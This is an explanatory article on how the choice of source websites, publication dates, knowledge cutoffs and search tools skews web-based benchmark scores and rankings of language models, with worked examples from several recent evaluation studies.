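# How source mix and publication dates bias web-dependent evaluations of language models

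## How sources and dates enter a score

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. An evaluation, or benchmark, scores such models, usually with a set of questions and an answer key. Many evaluations depend on the web, either because their questions are written from news articles, encyclopedia entries or forum threads, or because the model can search the web while it answers. The score then depends not only on the model's ability but also on which sites the questions came from, when the source pages were published, and on which day the test ran.

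The source mix of an evaluation is the share of its questions that comes from each website, community, topic or language. Its date window is the period in which the facts or pages behind the questions appeared. Changing either one can change a model's score, and sometimes reverses the ranking of two models.

### Kinds of evaluation

Some evaluations are closed-book, meaning the model can't use search or other tools. It has to rely on its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly this way. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions for closed-book testing, such as the longitude of Lilongwe. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly. With tools on, scores were nearly perfect, so the set is not useful for comparing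 models that can search.

Other evaluations give the model a search tool and grade what it finds. The search layer, which consists of the index, ranking, filters and access permissions, determines which pages reach the model. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran a closed-book test and a search test on the same 15 models. GPT-4.1 scored 51.5% on the closed-book test, ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus at 30.6%, but Claude led on the search test with 73.2% to GPT-4.1's 64.6%. The two tests use different questions, so the reversal doesn't cleanly measure what search adds. Still, someone choosing between these models based on only one test would pick a different model depending on which test they used.

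To count citations, a researcher gives a chatbot a set of prompts and records which sites its answers link to. A site's citation share is the percentage of those links that lead to it. If the answers contain 1,000 links and 50 lead to Reddit, Reddit's share is 5%. The share depends on the choice of prompts and the day of the test, even though there are no right or wrong links to grade.

### From a web page to a grade

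*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of recent events, shows how news articles enter a model's score. The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted some 8,400 questions from the articles. The researchers reviewed the drafts by hand, removed those that were easy to guess, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, and kept 1,713. One of these is about a fatal shooting outside a New York City hotel early on December 4, 2024. The gold answer, which is the answer counted as correct, names the victim as Brian Thompson, chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. Each model gets the question with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it does not know. DeepSeek-V3 compares the reply with the gold answer and awards 0, 1 or 2 points.

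Source and date can affect the grade at five points: the training data, the choice of questions, the search layer, the state of the page on test day, and the gold answer. The search layer and the state of the page matter during the test only if the model is allowed to search.

A model with no search tool can name Thompson only if its training data contained pages about the shooting. The knowledge cutoff is the date that a developer states as the end of a model's training data, and it can vary a good deal between models available on the same day. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page from September 2026, compares four models with what the company calls "reliable" cutoffs of February 2025, January 2026, May 2026 and June 2026. A model's knowledge is fullest up to its reliable cutoff, and the page gives a separate date for the end of the training data (both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1).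 A month later, Anthropic's *Models overview* showed June 2026 for every model in a renewed line-up. A single stated date also hides differences between websites, because a model's knowledge of a particular source may run to a different date, called its effective cutoff for that source.

Sources also enter a score through the choice of questions. Of the 1,713 questions in LLMLagBench, 594 came from *The Independent* and 277 from the *Daily Mail*, so two British newspapers supplied just over half the test. The BBC supplied 58. All eleven outlets are British or American. *The Independent* counts ten times as much as the BBC because of which articles the collection happened to contain, and nothing suggests that the researchers intended this. Such accidents are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 27.0% relied at least in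 part on convenience sampling, taking questions from whatever data is easy to get, while only 17.1% used any random sampling.

Haas and colleagues found that 119 questions in SimpleQA, the OpenAI question set from which they made their own, were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. These made up 2.7% of the total. Access rules can also shift the source mix. The researchers dropped every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their content, which removed 809 of the 2,664 questions remaining at that point.

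If a model is allowed to search, the search engine determines whether it sees a page about the shooting, so two models with different search engines are in effect taking different tests. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave every model the same tool, the Brave Search interface, with the same description of it. That makes the comparison between models fair, but the scores still depend on Brave's index and might differ with another.

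Publishers also edit, move or remove pages between the day someone writes a question and the day a model answers it. Haas and colleagues found reference links in SimpleQA that no longer worked or led to irrelevant pages. Temporal drift is the general term for changes over time in web pages, search results or correct answers that alter a score even though the model is the same.

The gold answer can also go out of date. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of the European Central Bank's interest rate. The paper sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". For 1,121 of the questions, how soon the answer changes depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for instance, can change several times a day during the Games and then not for years.

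Benchmark authors deal with changing facts in two ways. A static benchmark keeps the same questions after publication, so its answers need to stay correct over time. Cheng and colleagues had three people check each search question and kept it only if all three judged its answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. A live benchmark regularly replaces its questions with newer ones. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), for example, generates questions from successive copies of the public database Wikidata.

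Sources can publish different values even for a fact that never changes. Haas and colleagues removed questions for which sources gave more than one distinct answer, and for many numbers they added a tolerance to the answer key. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the original gold answer was 8,282, and a model that replied 8,333 got no credit. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 is now correct.

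### The score as a weighted average

An ordinary benchmark score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It comes to the same thing to sort the questions into groups by source and date, work out the accuracy within each group, and average the groups according to their size:

S = Σ w(source, date) × accuracy(source, date)

Here w(source, date) is the share of all questions that come from that source and period, and the shares add up to 1. The accuracies measure the model's performance with a given search layer and set of gold answers. Whoever builds the benchmark chooses the weights w, deliberately or by default. There is no inherently correct number of questions about 2025 that should come from newspapers, for example.

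Suppose a test has only two sources, news sites and forums. Model A answers 80% of the news questions and 50% of the forum questions. Model B answers 70% and 65%.

| Share of news questions | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71 | 68.5 | A |
| 60% | 68 | 68 | tie |
| 40% | 62 | 67 | B |

With news at 70%, model A scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71. Both models stay the same throughout the table. If p is the news share, A's lead over B is 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15, which is zero at p = 0.6. Each increase of ten percentage points in the news share raises A's lead by 2.5 points.

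The same algebra shows when a ranking is safe from changes in the source mix. A model that is ahead on every source stays ahead under any weights, so a reversal requires each model to lead on at least one source and a shift in the mix large enough to overcome the lead. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, proved a general version with difficulty in place of source. They compare the benchmark's distribution of question difficulty with the distribution the evaluator cares about. The distance between the two, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty, limits how far the benchmark can distort that gap. The benchmark cannot reverse a true lead larger than this limit.

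Real models have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled questions from dozens of existing benchmarks, labelled them by subject and tested 15 models whose weights are public. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that was better on science questions was worse on art and sports. The study then drew sets of 1,000 English questions in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of well-known evaluations. A model's average accuracy moved by 3.39 percentage points between the mixes, and by 4.95 for the model that moved most. These modest changes came from varying the topics, not the websites, but the scores of leading models often differ by less.

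Rankings can change more than scores. *Dual Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents in four domains, first weighted every task equally, then every domain equally. GPT 6 Astra ranked first under both weightings, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth to second. The paper cautions that such changes in rank are not evidence of a statistically significant difference between the models.

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the same models agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on the square of how many places each model moved, so one long jump counts for more than several short ones. With five models there are ten pairs, so if only the top two swap, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and rho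 is 0.9. Swapping only the bottom two gives the same values, so a high rank correlation does not guarantee that the top model stayed the same. Rank correlation also stays the same if every model's score falls but the order doesn't change. *AcuityBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, therefore reports the largest change of rank alongside tau and rho, and also examines the scores themselves.

### Dates as weights

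Dates affect a score through the same formula, but while two models may be about equally good on most websites, an event that falls between their cutoffs is in only one model's training data.

Suppose a closed-book test has the same number of questions about each month of 2025. Two models each correctly answer 80% of the questions about events before their own cutoff and, by guessing, 10% of those about later events. The model with a cutoff at the end of March scores 3/12 × 80 + 9/12 × 10 = 27.5%, and the model with a cutoff at the end of September scores 9/12 × 80 + 3/12 × 10 = 62.5%.

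The two models perform equally well before their own cutoffs and equally well after them, yet their scores differ by 35 points. Each extra month of training data adds almost six points on this test. Whether the test shows a difference depends on the dates its author chose. A test about 2024 would have given both models 80%, and a test about the last three months of 2025 would have given both 10%.

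Pęzik and colleagues tested a real pair of models much like this one. They used a statistical method to find the date when each model's scores suddenly drop, which was the end of October 2023 for GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and mid-July 2024 for DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version). Before their drops, the two models scored almost the same, at 1.46 and 1.48 points out of 2. Over the whole test, GPT-4o averaged 0.88 and DeepSeek-R1 1.14. At about seven questions a week, some 260 questions fall between the two dates. At nearly 1.5 points each, they add roughly 0.22 to DeepSeek-R1's average over 1,713 questions, so most of the 0.26 gap comes from the dates. Some of the rest probably comes from how often the models declined to answer. After its drop, GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 61%, and only an attempted answer can earn points.

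One remedy is to use only events that happened either before every tested model's cutoff or after all the cutoffs. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the stated cutoff of every model tested on them, and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after all the cutoffs. It also tests each model on each question without supporting text to see what the model can already answer, because a model may be unable to answer questions about an event even if the event predates its cutoff.

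Source and date are also hard to separate, which is why the weights in the formula depend on both together. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict new text from several websites. Their performance held steady over time on new Wikipedia text but gradually declined on new BBC text. The researchers had GPT-4o classify a sample of about 500 pieces, and it labeled nearly 98% of the Wikipedia text as being about historical matters and about 92% of the BBC text as being about recent ones. For example, a Wikipedia article from January 2017 titled "History of India" is a new page with old content. An evaluation that dates its questions by when a page appeared can therefore look recent but barely test recent knowledge.

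Each new edition of a live benchmark moves the date window forward, which makes it a different test. An older model's score can therefore fall from one edition to the next even though the model has not changed.

### When the effect is a bias

Whether a source or date effect is a bias depends on the claim people make with the score, so the effect does not in itself make the score wrong. Bean and colleagues discuss this as construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how far a score is evidence for that claim.

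A newsroom that needs a model to answer questions about 2025 without search should prefer the model with the September cutoff to the one with the March cutoff. The scores of 62.5% and 27.5% are a fair statement of its advantage, because the newsroom wants to know the effect of the date. If the September model's developer presents the same figures as proof that its model has learned more facts in general, or that its training method is better, the figures are biased, since nearly any model gains from six more months of news.

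The same goes for sources. A test made of forum questions is legitimate for choosing a model to answer such questions. Using it to measure general knowledge would require an argument that forums are representative of other sources. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The statistics of generalized accuracy account for chance in which questions were included, but they do not correct a lopsided source mix, because the population of "similar questions" will be lopsided in the same way.

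Cheng and colleagues wanted their closed-book test to measure general recall more fairly, so they accepted only answers that Wikipedia confirms, reasoning that practically every developer trains on Wikipedia. This removes one unfair difference between models, but it also limits the test to what Wikipedia covers.

Claims about skill at searching are the hardest to support, because a model that already knows the answer does not need to search well. Cheng and colleagues point out that the ideal question has an answer that is absent from the training data and present in the search results. They did not try to guarantee this, since models differ in their training data and cutoffs. They used obscure subjects and multi-step questions, and removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. A model with more parametric knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Flash may still know some of the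 remaining answers, and this is more likely when the facts are older. BrowseComp, a widely used test of search agents, has the same problem.

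## One model, different cutoffs for different sources

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea that a model has a separate effective cutoff for each source. It defines this cutoff as the date of the version of the source that the model matches most closely. In the paper's example, a user asks a chatbot for tax advice. The developer advertises a 2023 cutoff, but the model's knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022, so the advice is out of date.

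### How the method works

The method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives each actual next token a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives each one 1/10. Low perplexity means the text is familiar or easy to predict. A model trained on many copies of an article as it stood in January 2021 will usually predict that version better than the January 2023 version, in which editors have changed some names, numbers and sentences.

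The researchers took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, leaving out topics that did not exist in 2016, and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They also collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. The news collection ends there because Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of the web, removed the newspaper's articles from its recent crawls over copyright concerns.

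For each month, they measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every article, which meant 512 tokens for Wikipedia and 256 for the shorter news pieces. They discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest, so that oddities such as an article that was only a redirect for one month would not distort the curve. Then they scaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

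relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

The effective cutoff is the month where this value is 0. For Wikipedia, the lowest point shows which version of the same articles the model matches best. Each month of news contains different articles, so for news, a rise in perplexity indicates where the training data end.

### Results for news and Wikipedia

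For news, Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested only models whose web data end in 2020. As expected, each model's perplexity on *Times* articles began to rise early that year.

For Wikipedia, the effective cutoff depended on the training set. The early open models GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were trained only on the Pile, a public collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from about March 2020, so their effective cutoff matches the date of the copy.

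RedPajamas, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Using the copy's date as the model's cutoff for Wikipedia would therefore be wrong by almost four years.

FalconRW's developers trained it on RefinedWeb, a set of web pages crawled between 2008 and February 2023, and excluded every page from wikipedia.org. The model still learned Wikipedia text from other websites that copy it. It predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from late 2019 to early 2021 best, and those from around January 2020 best of all.

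### Old pages and near-duplicates

To find out why the dates were so early, the researchers searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for copies of the same articles. They used the opening of each article as the query and compared the ten best matches with every monthly version of the article. They counted a match as a copy if changing at most 20% of its characters would turn it into one of those versions, and assigned each copy to the month whose version it resembled most. The months with many copies were roughly the months with low perplexity.

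One cause is that new crawls contain old pages. A Common Crawl release from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, because other sites copied the articles years ago and never updated them. In the RedPajamas training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the data included a complete 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Adding newer crawls therefore moves the effective cutoff forward by less than their dates suggest.

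The other cause is incomplete deduplication. Developers try to remove repeated documents from training data, but their programs often miss copies with tiny differences. If many copies of an old version remain, they influence the model more than a single copy of the current version. Cheng, Marone and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty in RefinedWeb that differed only in the reference numbers. In C4, a public training set made from one April 2019 crawl, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed only in white space. The article on Adam Sandler appeared ten times in the RedPajamas web data.

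A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. Standard Pythia was trained on the Pile, in which the same copy of Wikipedia was deliberately included three times, and it shows a sharp minimum at that copy's date. The other version was trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacks the intentional repeats but still has many accidental ones. Its minimum is less sharp and comes earlier, closer to the date of the older Wikipedia text in the web crawls.

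### Limits of the method

The method requires the probability a model gives each token, which most commercial services do not fully provide. The main results therefore come from open models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. The researchers also tried three models with public weights but undisclosed training data. Mistral and LLaMA-2 matched Wikipedia versions from well before their release, while Google's Gemma matched versions from about 2021. The researchers could not check these dates against the training data, so they called the dates speculation and left them out of the main results.

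Model size seems to matter little within a family. The minimum fell at the same date across Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters, and likewise across LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion. The dates also stayed the same with samples of only 100 articles a month, but became unreliable at 50. Neither check shows how a newer model trained differently would behave.

Scaling from 0 to 1 also hides how pronounced a minimum is. Suppose one model's monthly averages run from 12.0 to 12.2 and another's from 12.0 to 18.0. After scaling, both curves touch 0 and 1, even though the first model's averages barely differ between versions. FalconRW's low stretch lasted more than a year, so naming a single month as its cutoff would be too precise. Cheng, Marone and colleagues advise treating an effective cutoff as a spread of dates.

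Low perplexity on old wording doesn't mean that a model lacks newer facts. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the Wikipedia method with a test based on verb tenses. They gave models the opening "In 1960 there", with a different year each time, and recorded whether a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "will" was more probable as the next word. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable. Across 13 models, this year differed from the stated end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. The Wikipedia method gave 2019 for both RedPajamas and Llama 3.1 8B, while the tense test gave 2021 for RedPajamas and 2022 for Llama 3.1 8B.

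The Wikipedia method therefore gives a poor estimate of a model's overall cutoff, although its inventors proposed it for dating one source at a time. The Wikipedia versions it uses end in April 2023, so it could not have returned Llama 3.1's stated cutoff of December 2023. That limit explains at most eight of the 55 months between the method's estimate and the stated cutoff.

News questions give yet another cutoff date for the same model. In LLMLagBench, the closed-book news test by Pęzik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's scores dropped at questions about news from March 2023.

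| Evidence | Date for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Meta's stated cutoff | December 2023 |
| Drop in scores on news questions | March 2023 |
| Verb tenses | 2022 |
| Best-matching Wikipedia text | May 2019 |

The news test used the instruction-following version of the model, and the verb and Wikipedia tests used the base model, but both versions share the same initial training. No single row gives the model's true cutoff.

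### Dating models by news questions

LLMLagBench needs only a model's answers, so it also works for commercial models. Pęzik and colleagues detect sudden drops in score with a method that can find several in one model.

The average score for xAI's Grok-4 stayed at about 1.7 out of 2 from early 2021 until late 2024. It then fell in two steps six weeks apart, while the share of questions the model declined rose from 6.5% to 77%. The late-2024 estimate matches xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, but when the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023. Other models' answers were even further off, so asking a model is not a reliable way to find its cutoff. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, although OpenAI states a cutoff of mid-2024 and the model's scores dropped in September 2023.

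Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two partial cutoffs. It averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial training run, which the company then extended with a narrower selection of newer text.

Their own results give some reason to doubt this. At least eleven models from nine companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Moonshot, had their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies finished a training phase at the same time. The questions may have become harder then, for instance because the mix of stories changed, or the companies may have used some of the same web data. Grok-4 showed no drop there, so the questions were still answerable. A partial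 cutoff is better evidence about a particular model if other models do not share it.

A drop in score can also reflect how a model was trained to respond more than what information it learned. Some developers train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if the answer is in the weights. The researchers therefore report how often each model declines alongside its score.

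### Text that accumulates after an event

Even a source that runs up to the cutoff covers its last months less fully, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose an event leads to 100 web pages in its first month and 20 in each later month. A model whose training data end one month after the event can learn from 100 pages. A model whose data end two years after it can learn from 100 + 23 × 20 = 560. The event is before the cutoff in both cases, but the second model has over five times as much text about it.

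Software libraries are useful for studying this effect because every change has an exact release date. A library is a collection of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own code. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). Models had to fill in a missing function call, identify a function from its description, or recall which inputs it takes. Some functions stayed the same in every version, while others were changed, added or removed.

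The researchers then grouped the results by when each version came out relative to the model's stated cutoff, in ten-month steps. For models whose cutoffs fell within the range of versions, scores on the changing functions dropped by 4.8 points over periods entirely before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on the unchanged functions stayed flat. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are later than every version in the test, also did worse on the changing functions as the versions got newer.

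Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training. This fits their finding that many public projects still use library versions several years old, so examples of a new version accumulate slowly. Scores on unchanged functions stayed flat, which rules out a general weakness with recent releases. However, newly added functions may be more specialised and harder to recall anyway, and the researchers could not count the examples in the companies' training data.

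More time to reason did not remove the pattern. When GPT-5.1 answered directly, the gap on PyTorch between unchanged and changing functions grew from 7.5 points for the oldest version to 24.8 for the newest. When it reasoned first, the gap grew from 5.2 to 21.7. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions, each of which named the version. The model never used the tool, which can make up for thin knowledge only if the model detects that it needs to search.

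Something similar happens with scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell real citations from invented ones. GPT-5.4, which has a stated cutoff of August 2025, wrongly flagged 41.3% of a set of real papers from 2024 and 2025 that predated the cutoff. Publication before the cutoff therefore did not ensure that the model would recognise a paper. Models with earlier cutoffs mostly did worse, and those with the latest cutoffs did far better.

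### When the older answer wins

A model may also have learned a new fact and still give the old one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests 67 models on these changes. A typical question names a ward by its old address and asks which province it is in. The paper counts a model as knowing about the reform if it named the new province for at least half of the relevant wards when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. At least 20 models met this threshold.

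When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Most named the old province instead. Adding "as of" and a recent month and year to the question brought six models to 100%. An ordinary closed-book test would have placed most of these models' knowledge cutoffs before July 2025. Mentioning the reform can make a model's knowledge seem more recent than it is, because the question then reveals that something has changed. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass, went from 0% to 43% correct once the question mentioned the reform, probably by guessing which neighbouring provinces had merged.

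Phan and Nguyen suggest that models favor the old map because there is so much more text about it, but they did not measure training data. The wording of the questions may also explain the result, since an old address contains a district that no longer exists and a model could reasonably take the question to be about the old map. To check this, the researchers asked about wards by their new names, without any district. For the names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek's model still gave the old province 82% of the time. With this wording, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 switched to mostly putting the new province first. Some models therefore seem to default to the old map, while others were responding to the form of the address.

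Grading also affects the results here. On the plain questions about old addresses, Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually by giving the old province and adding that it had since changed. A strict answer key scores such answers the same as those that show no knowledge of the reform.

The models also knew less about the event's finer details. DeepSeek's model, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer named the right new province for 68–84% of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reform, but the right new ward for at most 4% of those that had been renamed. News reports everywhere gave the number of provinces, but few pages cover what happened to a single rural commune. Two tests of the same event could therefore give the same model different cutoffs, one before the reform and one after it.

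### Differences between countries and subjects

Recall also varies with place. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events, and the news articles those lists cite, to produce more than 23,000 questions about events from 2015 to April 2025. The questions cover 22 countries and a "World" category. The researchers tested nine models, all with cutoffs in 2023 or later.

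Over the whole set, GPT-4.1 led the second-best model, GPT-4o, by 14 points. On events before 2023, which both models' training data cover, the lead was only 2 points. Most of the improvement between the two releases came from newer training data.

The differences between countries did not shrink in the same way. Accuracy on some countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, was up to 41 points lower than on the United States, and the largest gap was still 40 points for events before 2023. The problem here is weak coverage throughout the period rather than an early cutoff. If a model knows little about a country in any year, its scores have less room to fall at the cutoff.

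Question dates also vary by country. About 81% of the questions on Germany concern 2023–2025, compared with 15% of those on Mexico, so a model with an old cutoff is at a much greater disadvantage on Germany over the full set. Restricting the comparison to events before 2023 fixes this, but leaves few questions for some countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo has only 31, each in English and French, so its figure is imprecise.

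*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found comparable differences between subjects, using questions to which sources give two different answers. Models recalled both answers for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs, and 6.2% of those about consumer products. The paper suggests this is partly because developers include Wikipedia several times in their training data, which gives prominent people and events more weight than product prices or vote counts.

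### Choosing questions around a cutoff

An evaluator who wants questions that a model cannot have memorised usually picks pages from after its cutoff, but a cutoff estimated from one source may be too early for another. Llama 3.1 8B's best-matching Wikipedia text dates from May 2019, while its scores on news did not drop until March 2023. If an evaluator used the May 2019 date and wrote questions from news articles about 2021, the model would be able to answer some of them from its training data.

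The stated cutoff is a safer boundary if it covers all of the training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found that some developers give separate dates for separate stages. The data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra run to September 2025 for pre-training, the initial stage on a large body of text, and to May 2026 for the later stage that shapes the model's behaviour. An evaluator who used only the September date would treat questions from early 2026 as new to the model, although the later stage may have covered them. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot stated no cutoff in the sources the review examined, so evaluators have to estimate one.

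When several models are tested, a single date also may not fall after all of their cutoffs. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, counts puzzles posted from May 1, 2026 as recent. That date is later than the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models tested, but the other three have cutoffs in June. The evaluation set includes only 56 recent puzzles, and the paper calls them a useful check rather than a decisive test. A date after all nine cutoffs would have left even fewer.

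Evaluators also need to be careful about treating questions from before the cutoff as known. *ScienceMeter* (2025) leaves a margin of about three months on each side of the cutoff, because papers often appear online months before their official publication date. For models with a December 2023 cutoff, it takes its known papers from October 2022 to September 2023 and its new ones from March 2024 on. This margin is long enough to account for early online release but too short to account for thin coverage, which in LibEvoBench lowered scores over periods of ten months or more before the cutoff. Testing the model on the chosen source month by month, without search, would show where its knowledge starts to decline.

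Even with a well-placed boundary, the questions on either side may differ in more than their dates. In *norregel* (2026), a test of dated figures in Norwegian law, items from after the cutoff had more earlier values than items from before it. This gave a model more outdated figures to confuse with the current one, and the test's main measure could not separate this effect from that of the cutoff. One way to deal with this problem is to include unchanged functions from the same releases as the changing ones, as LibEvoBench does. If the newer releases had been harder in general, scores on both would have fallen.

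## Removing one community's posts from a medical benchmark

An evaluator can measure how much one source affects a ranking by removing its questions, scoring every model again and comparing the new ranking with the old one. This sets the source's weight to zero in the weighted average and scales up the others. *AcuityBench* reports this leave-one-source-out test for a benchmark with five sources, one of them a Reddit community. The benchmark measures how well models judge the urgency of a medical problem, not what they know about recent events. The test isolates the source effect well because the models, the answer scale and the scoring rule stay the same when a source is removed.

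### Five sources on one scale

Each case describes a patient, and the model chooses one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians independently rated most of the 914 cases, and the rest kept the labels from their original datasets. The accuracy scores cover only the 527 cases with a single agreed level.

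Nearly half of these come from HealthBench, an OpenAI test made of conversations between users and a chatbot. About a third are posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms and verified clinicians reply. Two smaller sets, Ramaswamy and Semigran, named after the researchers who published them, contain short case descriptions by clinicians. The smallest, PMR-Synthetic, consists of invented messages to a doctor's office, each paired with the anonymised record of a real patient.

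| Source removed | Cases | Share that are emergencies | Mean accuracy on these cases | Kendall's tau with full ranking | Largest change of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 180 | 23% | 61.1% | 0.758 | 5 |
| HealthBench | 250 | 75% | 79.4% | 0.848 | 3 |
| Ramaswamy | 44 | 27% | 72.2% | 0.970 | 1 |
| Semigran | 34 | 50% | 59.6% | 0.970 | 1 |
| PMR-Synthetic | 19 | 16% | 59.8% | 0.970 | 1 |

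The twelve models form 66 pairs, and a tau of 0.758 means that eight pairs changed order when the Reddit posts were removed. Five of the eight involve GPT-5-mini, which fell from third place to eighth. Its score only dropped from 78.0% to 77.8%, but the five models that overtook it had all done much worse on the Reddit posts than on the other cases, so removing the posts raised their scores by roughly 3 to 9 points.

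Without HealthBench, five pairs of models changed order and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from second to fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 63.0% to 49.5%, the largest change in any model's score. HealthBench is the bigger source, but removing it changed the ranking less than removing Reddit did, because the models' accuracy varies less on HealthBench (62% to 90%) than on Reddit (37% to 85%).

Removing any of the other three sources changed the order of only one pair. This is weak evidence about how unusual those sources are, because even the largest makes up only 8% of the cases.

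Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last in all five removals, but removing Reddit cut Opus's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro from 6 points to about half a point. Other mixes could still change the ranking, and on the Ramaswamy cases alone Opus would have come fourth. The ranking also depended on the answer format. When the models replied in ordinary conversation and a second model inferred the urgency they had conveyed, Opus came sixth on the same 527 cases.

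### Near-ties

Some of the models that changed places had nearly equal scores in the full ranking, where those in third to sixth place were within two points of each other.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how often such small leads hold when the questions change. They took five well-known benchmarks and selected the half of each one's questions that least favored any model family, such as Llama or Qwen, after accounting for overall ability. They weighted the selected questions to keep the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

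The overall rankings hardly changed, with a tau between 0.900 and 0.948. But on four of the benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% switched order. With random halves of the same benchmarks, typically 11.4% to 25.2% switched. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third of the pairs switched either way. A lead of less than a point can therefore easily reverse even when the questions change at random, and more easily when the change affects what particular families are good at. Zheng and Yang changed the questions within each benchmark, not the websites behind them, so their percentages do not apply directly to a change of source.

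Omitting a whole subject from a benchmark can change the order in which models rank. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine versions of one Qwen model that differed in how their training data were selected or weighted. It ranked them on a balanced set of twelve mathematics, logic and science benchmarks, then on a set of six with five in mathematics, one in science and none in logic. The two rankings tended to be opposite (Spearman's rho = −0.33), but the second may have reflected little more than noise, because all nine versions scored within 0.90 points of each other on the six benchmarks. When the researchers kept all twelve benchmarks and changed only their weights, the rankings largely agreed.

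### Why forum posts differ

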